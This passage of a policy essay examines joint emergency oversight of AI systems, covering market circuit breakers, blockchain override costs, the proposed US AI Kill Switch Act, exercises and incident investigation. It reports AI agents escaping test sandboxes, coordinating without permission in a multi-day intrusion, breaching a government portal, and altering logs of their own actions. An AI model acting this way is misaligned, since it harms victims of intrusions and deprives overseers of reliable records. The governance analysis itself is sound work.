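The temporary order needs the most careful drafting. If it stays in force until the joint body ends it, a deadlock would in effect make it permanent. If it lapses unless the body confirms it, one absent member could end a justified order under a unanimity rule, so confirmation by a binding majority vote is safer.

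Officials also need to see what a system is doing as it acts, but regulators mostly review events afterwards. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that retrospective oversight stops working as a way to manage risk once AI systems act autonomously. They want reviewers to have real-time access to logs, clear escalation routes and possibly the authority to suspend a system, which they think is feasible only if much of the supervision is itself automated. Their paper is a legal analysis of British and EU regulation, and they did not test the idea.

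### What market circuit breakers have shown

Stock and futures exchanges have the longest record of using automatic stops. During the 2010 Flash Crash, an exchange's software paused futures trading for five seconds because the waiting orders would have pushed the price outside a set range. The pause did not cover shares.

In 2012 the SEC approved the limit-up limit-down rule to protect individual shares. For most large companies, exchanges reject trades more than 5% above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. The rule would have blocked the penny trades of 2010.

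It performed much worse on 24 August 2015, when US markets opened sharply lower amid fears about the Chinese economy. Exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share, were hit hardest. Traders value these funds using the prices of the shares they hold, but nearly half of those shares had not started trading at the New York Stock Exchange's opening because of safeguards against a sell-off, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Fund prices fell fast and triggered many five-minute halts. Of the 1,278 halts that day, 1,058 were in just 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each.

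One safeguard had therefore helped to trigger another, but this can't be the whole explanation. A large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index was also extremely volatile, although every Nasdaq-listed share opened on time, and 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts. The SEC's staff found that opening procedures and trading rules had made the turmoil worse, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. They also examined another weakness, the lack of a uniform approach among exchanges, according to the National Law Review's *Research Note* (2016).

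Market-wide circuit breakers pause all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. A 13% fall brings another pause, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The exchanges adopted the first version in 1988. The breakers did not trigger during the Flash Crash, and after it regulators narrowed the thresholds and replaced the Dow Jones index with the S&P 500. IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* (2020) calls the S&P 500 a better basis for coordinating share and futures halts.

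The circuit breakers had triggered only once, in 1997, before the pandemic set them off on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. On the first three days, prices recovered slightly after the pause, then fell again and closed lower still, according to Sidley (2020). On 18 March, the index closed down just over 5%. The halts did not stop the falls, but they were meant to give traders time to think, and much of the fall reflected real news about the pandemic.

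A World Federation of Exchanges study found that share returns stabilised and selling pressure eased when trading resumed after the halts. But the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which makes trading more expensive, as Investment Executive notes. The study found no "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so bring it on. Traders held back just before the halts, according to Global Trading. The federation represents exchanges, so it has an interest in the result.

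*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* also found wider price gaps and more volatility immediately after reopening. But the halts raised trading volume and brought in buyers for the shares that had fallen most, and the study concludes that they helped on balance. It also found that exchanges reopened at noticeably different times. Both studies rest on four halts within ten days, all from the same shock, so they provide little evidence of how a breaker would perform in a different kind of crisis.

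Halting linked markets at the same time is still difficult. Optiver complains in *Market-wide circuit breakers* that futures follow a different rule outside normal hours, which can make their prices diverge from share prices. Optiver trades in these markets and would gain if they ran more smoothly, but its complaint fits what happened in 2010 and 2015.

The exchanges did at least keep checking the circuit breakers. At the SEC's request, they and FINRA studied the March halts for the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The rule had been a pilot for years, and the New York Stock Exchange asked the SEC to make it permanent.

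Automatic stops suit particular actions, such as rerouting traffic or cutting off a depot, better than whole systems. A city has no single number like the S&P 500 that shows within seconds how the whole system is doing. An ambulance service also can't close for 15 minutes with little harm, as a stock market can.

### A cost model from blockchains

The most systematic study of emergency stops comes from the field of blockchains, which are shared records that many computers keep together. Programs called protocols run on them and often hold large sums. Designers tend to promise that nobody can interfere with these programs, but many have built in an override because a thief who finds a flaw can empty a protocol in minutes.

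Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, sort overrides by two features. Scope is how much the override stops, from an entire blockchain down to a single account. Authority is who can trigger it: a few people with cryptographic keys, a delegated committee, or a vote of the whole community. They then give each design an expected cost:

Expected cost = S + Σ p(h) × (T × D(h) + B)

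Here p(h) is the probability of an incident of type h, D(h) is the damage it does per hour, and T is the number of hours the design takes to contain it. B is the disruption to people who had nothing to do with the incident. S is the standing centralisation cost, which arises even if nobody uses the override. On a blockchain, users trust a protocol less if somebody can freeze their money. For a public authority, S would include the risk of misuse and the investment that companies withhold because an official could switch them off.

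Suppose a city has a 50% chance of one serious incident a year, and any stop causes $500,000 of disruption. Giving a duty officer the power to order a stop has a standing cost of $1 million a year and contains harm in 30 minutes. Giving that power to a small committee has a standing cost of $300,000 a year and takes 75 minutes. A full joint decision has no standing cost but takes four hours. The table gives the expected annual cost of each option.

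| Damage per hour | Duty officer | Small committee | Full joint decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1.28 million | $0.61 million | $0.45 million |
| $1 million | $1.50 million | $1.18 million | $2.25 million |
| $10 million | $3.75 million | $6.80 million | $20.25 million |

Each design has smaller drawbacks than the others when damage occurs at a particular speed, which is a good reason to have a graduated set of powers rather than a single one.

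To test the model, Elem and Talmon collected 705 blockchain incidents from 2016 to 2026. An override could in theory have helped in 601 of them, and somebody used one in 130. They verified the timing and outcome of 52 cases.

| Who could act | Verified cases | Typical time to contain | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38% |
| Delegated committee | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54% |
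| Community vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 88% |

The times support the expected trade-off between speed and wide consent. The success rates are much harder to interpret. Elem and Talmon warn that the five community votes were mostly about recovering money, often after someone else had frozen it. Key holders and committees may also have faced different kinds of attack, so we can't conclude from the gap between 38% and 54% that committees work better.

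Narrow overrides did no worse than broad ones. Those aimed at one account or feature took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 114 for those that stopped a whole protocol or blockchain, and the narrow ones had slightly higher success rates on average. Fewer than 50 incidents accounted for about 80% of total losses, so a power that officials hardly ever use may still be worth having.

Several cases resemble steps on the ladder. The lending protocol Liqwid lets one member of its core team halt part of the system within 5 to 15 minutes if its price data fails, much as a duty officer would act from a playbook. The response to the May 2025 theft of $220 million from the Cetus exchange on the Sui blockchain was close to a temporary order followed by confirmation. The operators of Sui's computers froze $162 million, and a vote then approved the recovery with 90.9% of the voting stake in favour.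 Gnosis Chain recovered $9.4 million through a community decision that took about 30 days.

Overrides have failed in other cases. Sonic Labs froze a suspected attacker's accounts within two hours, but 78.5% of the funds still escaped because the attacker had a way to approve transfers from another address. At Balancer, the power to pause some older pools had expired before an attack in November 2025, so nobody could stop the theft there, although the team paused newer pools. Having each order expire is a safeguard, but if the power to issue orders also expires, it can be unavailable in an emergency.

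The ordering of response times probably carries over to public authorities, since gathering more people takes longer anywhere. The practice of freezing first and deciding the rest later probably carries over too. The money values carry over badly, because Elem and Talmon estimate S partly from a protocol's market value and the tone of online comments, and a city has no market value. They describe S and B as aids to structured thinking rather than quantities a designer can measure with confidence.

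B causes a bigger difficulty because the model treats collateral disruption as a one-time shock, on the argument that a three-hour pause is not three times as disruptive as a one-hour pause. That may be true of a trading protocol, but it is false for ambulance dispatch, where every further hour affects new patients. Public authorities would need to add the harm from each hour that the stop lasts. They also can't rely on a later vote to put things right, because although a vote can return stolen money, it can't undo a patient's wait for an ambulance.

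### Plans that companies and agencies file beforehand

The quality of a duty officer's playbook depends on how well its writer knows what other organisations will do. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a Scenario Response Registry to collect that knowledge. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel with rotating members. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an "if-then" plan for these scenarios, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The registry's staff would compare the plans and point out gaps and overlaps.

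For a heatwave scenario, the filings might look like this:

- Grid operator: if load nears the limit, then cut flexible customers, including bus depots.
- Bus company: if depots lose power for more than an hour, then withdraw buses from service.
- City traffic department: if queues form on main roads, then send vehicles through side streets.
- Ambulance service: if calls rise, then send the crew with the shortest expected drive.

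Each plan is sensible, but none includes a step to warn the next organisation. Someone who reads all four together can see the chain before summer starts. Staff could then add a warning step, and the playbook could list the link that is easiest for duty officers to break. This is probably the registry's greatest value for joint oversight, because it reveals routine actions that would not appear in any incident report.

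Companies would have reasons not to file honestly, since a precise plan reduces their freedom and may expose weaknesses. Mengesha suggests giving companies with good plans easier access to public computing resources or government contracts, and requiring companies that file to post bonds, which they forfeit if they fail to act when their own trigger is met. The scenario library could be widely available while the plans stayed restricted. A minimum version would need only some scenarios, a few willing organisations, a body to review the plans and regular exercises.

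Nobody has built the registry yet. Mengesha warns that the panel may choose the wrong scenarios, companies may file plans that they can't or won't carry out, and officials may mistake a full registry for readiness. The bonds also create a risk that the proposal does not discuss. A company that would lose money by not acting may shut a system down as soon as its trigger is met, even when circumstances have made a shutdown the worse choice.

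In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make a similar case at the international level, arguing that governments in a crisis mostly use existing institutions and seldom create new ones. In the 2008 financial crisis, governments could act through central banks, finance ministries and the G20. During the WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017, some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough. Their managers had the power to shut the systems down but no playbook for deciding whether to do so.

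Chatham House therefore recommends drafting "off-the-shelf" agreements before a crisis. Their core obligations and wording would be fixed, while separate modules could be matched to the sector and type of crisis. Existing bodies would enforce the agreements. Within each country, contingency powers would take effect automatically under defined conditions. Officials could then demand data quickly and impose temporary operating restrictions, subject to judicial limits and strict transparency. Developers would build in circuit breakers, which trip when a model produces certain dangerous outputs, and kill switches, which pause or shut down the system.

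Its example of a ready draft is the amendment to the ozone treaty that phases down hydrofluorocarbons. The United States and others had prepared the text years before governments agreed to it in 2016. Drafting early saved time at the end, but the long wait shows that a draft can't replace the political will to adopt it. A city's authorities are in a better position because they can put a protocol into force before the summer and don't have to wait for a crisis to persuade them.

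### The US bill on shutting down AI models

The most concrete proposal for a national power is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop their models, cut off users or suspend particular accounts. It would initially cover systems developed using more than $100 million of computing power, at companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

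The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide on an emergency order, acting through the director of CISA and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The test is whether a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. That means one of the following:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
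- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The Secretary could then order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, up to a full shutdown. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. A company given an order would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to comply in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and a failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

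The test sets no minimum harm for a loss-of-control scenario, so a trivial departure from instructions could qualify, and only the word "proportionate" would then limit the response. But the incident must already have occurred, so an order could not be issued to prevent one. OpenAI's lawyers could also argue that the testing exclusion exempts a recent incident in which the company's models escaped a test environment during an internal evaluation and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident days before the bill appeared, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports.

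On the ladder, the order is closest to a temporary order by one authority, but it lacks two of that step's safeguards. The bill sets no expiry date, and no joint body has to confirm the order, since the other two officials are only consulted.

The bill has not become law. The U.S. House of Representatives lists it as H.R. 9917, and PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*, an undated tracking page, shows it in committee. In August its sponsor urged Congress to pass it before the end of the year (Congressman Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). If Congress does not, the bill will lapse in early January 2027 and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

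### The case against

Pre-agreed powers make some errors more likely because they remove the discussion in which someone might notice the mistake. An automatic stop with a badly chosen limit will repeat its error every time, and anyone who knows the limit may be able to trigger the stop on purpose. Elem and Talmon cite the risk of malicious triggering as one reason emergency shutdown mechanisms are hard to maintain, and the lending protocol MakerDAO has since retired its own.

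The powers can also be abused. A government could threaten to shut down a model to punish its developer, or to silence a service that criticises officials. Under the US bill, the company's first appeal goes to the same Secretary who issued the order. The company can go to court, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. Emergency powers can also be hard to end. Israel has repeatedly renewed its state of emergency since 1948, partly because other laws depend on it. By contrast, after the protocol StakeWise used an emergency power to recover $20.7 million, its team began a vote to give that power up.

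Expiry dates, published reasons and a second signature reduce these risks, but they do less to address the third objection, that other services may depend on the system officials stop. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, after a report that researchers had bypassed one model's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user, Roll Call reports. A fairly narrow order therefore stopped all use of the models. The department lifted the controls later that month.

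If the health authority stopped the dispatch AI during the heatwave because it was sending crews into congested streets, delays could get worse. Suppose five dispatchers take over by hand and each can handle 20 calls an hour. If 120 calls arrive every hour, the dispatchers can handle only 100 of them, and the queue grows by 20 an hour. After two hours, 40 callers are waiting, and the last of them will wait 24 minutes before anyone assigns a crew. The software's bad estimates had delayed crews by only six minutes. Dispatchers could take the most urgent calls first, but delays over the whole evening would still be worse than with the AI running.

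Stopping the other systems also carries risks. Without the traffic AI, the signals might fall back on outdated fixed timings. Without the grid AI, load could exceed the limit, and the network's protective equipment might then disconnect whole districts, including customers the AI would have kept connected. If the traffic and dispatch software both ran on one company's general-purpose model, a national order to shut down that model would stop both at once.

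The US bill requires the Secretary to consider backup systems and disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on what companies must be able to do, but not when issuing an order. Companies would have to tell users about an order "to the extent practicable", and probably only once it was in force. A city's playbook should be stricter and list, beside each stop, the services that depend on the system, what will replace it and how long the replacement can cope. For the dispatch AI on a hot evening, the entry might be "five dispatchers, less than an hour", in which case the duty officer would do better to leave the AI running and add a few minutes to its estimates.

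## Exercises, investigations and accountability

A playbook entry such as "five dispatchers, less than an hour" is only an estimate until it is tested. The ambulance service could test it on a quiet morning by having five dispatchers assign crews by hand and counting the calls they handle. A joint arrangement is harder to test because its weak points are usually in the links between organisations, so all of them have to take part in the exercise.

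### What each kind of exercise can measure

| Exercise | What happens | What it can measure | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Officials sit in one room and talk through a scenario | Whether they know who decides, what the law lets them share and where their plans contradict each other | Delays, because everyone is already in the room |
| Functional | Staff work from their own offices with their usual phones and forms, while controllers feed them invented events | The length of each step, agreement on the facts, conflicting orders | Whether anyone would answer on an ordinary night, because staff know the date |
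| No-notice | Controllers start without warning | How long it takes to reach people and convene them at an awkward hour | Later decisions, because controllers usually keep a surprise exercise short |

Manchester's health services used two of these formats within a week in March 2017, two months before the Arena bombing. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* describes a one-day tabletop, Exercise Elsa, in which 108 healthcare responders practised a new plan for distributing about 400 simulated casualties among hospitals. Exercise Socrates then ran in real time, with 187 simulated casualties from a mock bombing and gun attack at Manchester airport. This order makes sense because a tabletop can expose a flaw in the plan before hundreds of people spend a day acting it out. A FedScoop opinion article, *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), recommends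 the same sequence for cyber security.

Time to notify is the easiest result to measure. Controllers record when they told the first authority and when each of the others heard. The FedScoop article also recommends recording how long decisions took, whether the action worked, how it affected the service and whether partners received evidence they could use. If a responder can't reach anyone with the authority to act, that counts as a finding even when the technical detection was perfect.

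To test whether officials agree on the facts, controllers can use a method from Mica Endsley's work on situational awareness. They stop the exercise without warning, hide the screens and ask each participant the same questions individually. In the heatwave example, they might ask which depots have no power, when it should be restored and why the ambulances are late. Controllers should score agreement and accuracy separately, because officials who share a faulty database can all give the same wrong answer.

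Conflicting orders are easy to miss while everyone is busy. For example, the transport authority might close a side street to all traffic while the ambulance service is still sending crews down it. If three authorities each issue four orders, there are 48 pairs of orders from different authorities, any of which might conflict. Controllers therefore need all the orders in one list.

Exercises should also include the AI systems, because officials tend to imagine software behaving as its manual describes. Operators could run copies of the grid, traffic and dispatch systems on recorded data from an earlier hot day. They would have to check that the copies cannot reach live systems, because Anthropic's model did reach them and submitted real visa applications.

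How often to hold exercises depends on how rare the faults are. If a duty officer cannot be reached on 10% of nights, one exercise has a 10% chance of revealing the problem, and annual exercises would take 22 years to reach a 90% chance. A surprise phone call every week would have a 99.6% chance of revealing it within a year (1 − 0.9⁵²). If each call took five minutes, calling three authorities every week would use 13 hours of staff time a year. In the Medicare case, a test email in the middle of the night would have shown Services Australia that it checked the inbox only once a day.

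### Exercises with AI scenarios

The US government held its first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident in June 2024. CISA's partnership with industry, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, brought more than 50 AI experts from agencies and companies to a Microsoft office in Virginia for four hours. They worked through a simulated attack on an AI-enabled system and discussed how they would share information. A second exercise followed in San Francisco that September. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook for voluntary information sharing that drew on lessons from both exercises.

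Those exercises probably helped people in the field get to know one another, and led to a document that others could use. But the participants were mostly cyber security specialists dealing with an attack. The scenario did not require an energy regulator to give up part of its own target for the sake of ambulances. A four-hour tabletop exercise also could not show how long a real notification would take.

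In 2025 the research organisation RAND published lessons from a tabletop exercise in which players acted as the US National Security Council during cyberattacks on infrastructure. At first the players did not know whether a foreign state, criminals or an AI system acting on its own was responsible. They spent much of the discussion on that question because the right response depended on the answer. A city's duty officers would face a similar problem on a smaller scale, although they can often start reducing harm before they know the cause.

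Government AI institutes from several countries ran "joint testing exercises" in 2025. These tested AI agents rather than the officials who would respond to an incident. They are useful for agreeing on how to evaluate a model, but a joint body can learn very little from them about its own response chain.

### How little one exercise proves

Exercises seldom include a comparison group, but a rescue exercise in November 2012 did. *The Race to Save Lives* (Simon, Adini and colleagues, 2014) describes how Israeli and Jordanian emergency workers formed two mixed teams of eight on a university campus in Beer-Sheva. Both teams searched for the same 22 students, who were playing earthquake casualties. Both had radios, mobile phones and a walkie-talkie app, but only one could also use a Facebook group and Twitter.

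| Result | Team with social media | Team without |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties found | 21 of 22 (95.45%) | 19 of 22 (86.36%) |
| First casualty found | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Last casualty found | 55 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Average time to find a casualty | 27.2 minutes | 40.0 minutes |

The percentages make the first result look more precise than it is. The team with social media found everyone the other team found, plus two more, and both teams missed the same person. If chance had decided which team found each of those two, the same team would have found both half the time. According to the abstract, the social media team found "significantly more" casualties, but the paper's significance test compared the times, not how many people each team found.

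The difference in times is larger, with a p-value of 0.011. But that calculation treats the casualties as independent evidence, even though one team of eight found all of them. A good leader or a lucky choice of first building would have affected all of that team's times, and the exercise had only one team on each side of the comparison.

The organisers also posted clues about the casualties' locations on Facebook and Twitter, and gave the team more information when it interacted with them there, which would be expected to speed up its search. The internet worked throughout. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it might not after an earthquake, and they call for a larger study.

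For joint oversight, the more important limit is that both teams included Israelis and Jordanians. The exercise compared two ways of getting information, so it can't show whether they did better together than they would have separately. It does show that a mixed team from two countries could follow one procedure for an hour, which is worth knowing but falls well short of proving that joint bodies save lives.

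### Findings that nobody acts on

Authorities can identify a serious problem in an exercise and still fail to fix it. A year before the Manchester Arena attack, a counter-terrorism exercise in the city showed that the police duty officer had too much to do and was slow to inform the other emergency services, according to the public inquiry. In October 2016, the UK government rehearsed a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country was not prepared for a severe one. By June 2020, several months into the COVID-19 pandemic, officials had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations.

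Each finding from an exercise needs an owner and a deadline, and somebody has to repeat the relevant part of the exercise after the repair. As FedScoop points out, closing a repair ticket shows that somebody did the work, but not that the defence improved. For example, if the health authority could not find the energy regulator's night number, another official should try to find it at night after the repair.

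### Two incidents in which OpenAI held the evidence

After a real incident, investigators depend on the records that survive, which may belong to the company they are investigating. Twice in 2026, groups of AI agents that OpenAI had deployed for unrelated tasks coordinated with one another without permission. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares the two cases using published accounts. Tomer Simon also led the rescue study and now works at Microsoft.

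In an incident that began in May, agents made about 17,000 edits to a little-used public website. Because the traces were on a site that didn't belong to OpenAI, outside researchers called the Nightingale Collective could reconstruct much of what happened without OpenAI's consent. The site's moderator had already started deleting the agents' pages, but had no obvious public authority to report them to. The researchers could not determine whether the agents' tasks were part of training or an evaluation, though OpenAI could presumably tell from its records.

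The other incident happened during a test of agents' cyber security abilities. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated made contact, and about 700 of them took part in a several-day intrusion into another organisation. Here OpenAI held the main evidence and gave access to METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which published an investigation.

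OpenAI allowed the investigators to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, or one for every 40 agents, and they had to paraphrase the rest. The investigators warned that their automated tools may have overstated how much the agents coordinated. Other researchers can't check this because the full transcripts are not public, so Simon treats the public record as partial evidence that could be biased in either direction.

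A company may have good reasons to limit access to transcripts, which can reveal security weaknesses or help competitors copy a model. The difficulty is that OpenAI decided what to withhold about its own failure. Johnson (2026) reports in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that AI companies generally control the scope, terms and timing of outside groups' access. A public investigator could still keep dangerous details secret, but the investigator would decide which ones.

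The transcripts were not fully reliable either. Simon reports that agents had altered the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts examined. Companies and city operators should therefore store logs where the logged systems cannot change them. A few agents considered alerting a person, but none did, so authorities can't expect an early warning from the agents.

How soon outsiders learn of an incident also depends on who controls the evidence. Services Australia heard about the breach of its portal after 83 days because OpenAI had the only record that explained it. The Democratic senator Ed Markey complained in September that the public was learning the details of recent attacks "piecemeal".

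Some legal duties would help preserve evidence. Once the EU AI Act's postponed rules apply, a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report incidents and preserve forensic records for investigators, according to the Office of Representative Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

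### Who investigates afterwards

The usual model for an independent investigator is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes and other transport accidents. It can demand documents and testimony, but it cannot regulate or fine anyone. Companies involved in an accident may lend engineers to the investigation, but not lawyers or insurers. US law bars the board's conclusions from lawsuits for damages, which makes it somewhat easier for people to speak openly.

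The US National Transportation Safety Board's work on the January 2025 collision over Washington is close to what joint oversight needs. An Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The board could investigate both the Army and the Federal Aviation Administration, which ran air traffic control and had designed the helicopter route. It found that the aviation agency's data already contained more than 15,000 cases of airplanes and helicopters coming close to each other near the airport in about three years. Less than six weeks after the crash, long before finishing its investigation, the board issued an urgent recommendation to close part of the helicopter route when jets were using certain runways.

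The Cyber Safety Review Board was meant to investigate cyberattacks as the NTSB investigates accidents, but without the NTSB's legal powers. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022. Its part-time members were senior officials and people from private companies. The board produced three reports. In the best known, from 2024, it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion into its email service.

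Companies could refuse to cooperate with that board. At a January 2024 hearing, senators heard arguments about giving it the power to issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024). The Washington Times (2024) reported that Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, considered subpoenas useful where companies had profits to protect, while another witness disagreed. The newspaper also judged that conflicts of interest would be difficult to eliminate, because cyber security experts move between government and industry. Members could stand aside from particular cases, but in such a small field there would soon be no one left without a connection.

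In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign against telephone companies. An executive order had created the board, so the administration could stop its work without a vote in Congress.

Markey's bill would put a replacement into law. The table compares his proposal with the two US boards and with the Dutch Safety Board, which investigates accidents in many sectors.

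| Board | Members | Power to compel evidence | Independence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Transportation Safety Board | Five; the President appoints them and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms; at most three from one party | Yes | Separate agency that does not regulate or punish | Operating |
| US Cyber Safety Review Board | Up to 20 officials and private experts, part-time | No | Inside the Department of Homeland Security | Members dismissed in January 2025 |
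| Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations | Five, on the same terms as the transport board | Yes, subpoenas for witnesses | Separate from regulation and enforcement; would coordinate with the Commerce Secretary | Bill introduced in September 2026 |
| Dutch Safety Board | Three permanent members, with investigators and outside advisers | Yes | Independent by law; does not assign blame | Operating since 2005 |

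Markey's board would investigate attacks by AI agents that affect federal computer systems or critical infrastructure. It could also examine near-misses and gaps in federal oversight, but it would not assign legal fault. It would have its own engineers and forensic specialists. As Johnson describes it, the bill would not clearly cover an American company's agent breaking into an Australian portal, and it would not cover the heatwave, which involved no hacking.

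Other lawmakers have proposed different boards. A bill published in July by the Office of Senator Warner (2026) would have the Commerce Secretary set up an AI Risk Board within 90 days. Five federal officials, including the director of CISA, would choose the members, who would include outside experts, some of them from AI developers. These experts would bring knowledge that government lacks, but the board might face the same conflicts of interest as the Cyber Safety Review Board. In November, after a series of technology outages, a bipartisan group proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026). A board that investigated outages as well as attacks would come closer to covering cases like the heatwave.

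Fixed terms do not fully protect a board from the government. President Trump removed a member of the transport board in 2025 before his term ended, and members of Markey's board could be removed the same way.

The Dutch board seems the better model for investigating harm that passes between sectors. Its remit is broad enough to trace the harm from the bus depots to the patients, whereas a transport investigator might examine only the traffic AI and a board for AI attacks would never open the case. The Dutch board has also investigated digital failures, including the 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a company whose security certificates Dutch government websites relied on. A city could not afford its own board of this kind, so the national government would have to provide it.

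### The problem of many hands

An investigator that doesn't assign blame can explain what happened without settling who should answer for it. After the heatwave, the energy regulator could truthfully say that nobody told it about the ambulances, and the other two authorities could offer equally true excuses.

So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article. He preferred to judge each official by what they contributed and whether they had a good excuse. Ignorance is a good excuse only if the official could not reasonably have been expected to find out. Thompson rejected holding the person at the top responsible for everything, because this ignores what that person could have known or changed. He also rejected holding the whole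 group responsible, since that ignores the differences between its members and, in practice, may mean that nobody has to answer for the decision.

Joint bodies can make the problem worse, partly because they vote. In the earlier example, eight independent members each have a 0.9 probability of voting in favour, and the rule requires five votes. One member's vote changes the outcome only if exactly four of the other seven vote in favour, which has a probability of 35 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1³, or about 2.3%. In almost 98% of votes, then, a given member can truthfully say that the result would have been the same without them. If the rule requires unanimity, a member's vote matters whenever the other seven vote in favour, which happens 48% of the time, and if a single lead decides, that lead's decision always matters.

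Majority voting therefore spreads responsibility more thinly than the other two rules, which is a reason to have one authority issue each order under its own name, even when the whole body has discussed it. Members who vote for a bad order are still partly to blame, since they helped bring it about.

### Decision logs and named responsibility

A decision log records what officials decided, when, under what power and on what information. British emergency commanders often have a trained assistant whose only job during an incident is to keep the log. Three entries for the heatwave, with invented details, might read as follows.

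| Time | Decision | Who decided, and under what power | What they knew | Objections | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.22 p.m. | Restore power to one depot by 5.45 and cut a shopping centre's cooling | Energy regulator's duty officer, under a condition in the grid operator's licence | 60 buses short of charge; load close to the limit | A grid engineer was worried about a local cable | Grid control room |
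| 5.25 p.m. | Close named side streets to through traffic in two districts | Transport authority's duty officer, under the playbook | Crews six minutes late in both districts | None | City traffic department |
| 5.30 p.m. | Leave the dispatch AI running and add six minutes to its estimates | Health authority's duty officer, within its own mandate | Five dispatchers could cope for less than an hour | One dispatcher wanted to stop the software | Ambulance control room |

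The entry for 5.30 matters as much as the others because it records a decision not to stop the AI. Without this entry, an investigator might later assume that nobody had considered doing so. The column on what officials knew also protects them from being judged in hindsight, since a decision that turned out badly may have been sensible at the time.

Someone has to keep the log during an emergency, when staff are busiest. Officials who expect it to be used in court may write entries to defend themselves, or make the real decisions in unrecorded phone calls. The UK's COVID-19 inquiry had trouble recovering messages because some ministers and officials had deleted or lost them. Short entries in a fixed format help, as does a rule that an order takes effect only once it is in the log. For urgent orders, a voice recording could serve as the entry until someone has time to type it up.

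Naming one person for each action makes it harder to shift blame, but it can direct blame at the wrong person. A junior duty officer might be named as responsible for restoring power to the depot when the regulator's lawyers had told the officer not to order it. The person named should have the authority to act, and if they needed permission and someone refused it, the log should show who.

Logs also record names only for actions that somebody thought of, so no log would show who failed to call the bus company at 2.15 p.m. on the day of the heatwave. The authorities could deal with this by making one official responsible for each connection on their map of systems. If the bus depots lose power and the official responsible for their link to the grid does not call, investigators would at least know whom to ask.

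### Courts, auditors and parliaments

Courts can order an authority to explain its actions and can cancel an unlawful decision, as one did when MetLife challenged the Financial Stability Oversight Council. Legal challenges work best when they concern one decision by one body. A coordination cell often has no separate legal existence, so a patient's family would have to sue the authority that issued a particular order. If the complaint is that three authorities failed to communicate with one another, there may be no order to challenge. Judges also decide long after the event, when compensation is still possible but it is too late to shorten a patient's wait.

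Auditors are better placed to examine coordination because they do not need someone to bring a claim and can compare how several agencies behaved. The US Government Accountability Office did this with the two cyber coordination groups. But auditors' authority is often limited to one level of government. In the heatwave city, a national auditor might be able to examine the energy regulator but not the city's traffic department or the regional ambulance service. The agreement that creates a joint body should give one auditor access to all its members' records, or require the members' auditors to work together.

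Parliaments can question ministers in public and change the law, but they tend to divide their work much as governments do. An energy committee, a transport committee and a health committee could each hold a hearing on the heatwave and miss the connection. In 2004 the US commission on the September 11 attacks noted that the Department of Homeland Security answered to 88 committees and subcommittees of Congress. The department had to spend time on all of them, and probably none had a full view of its work.

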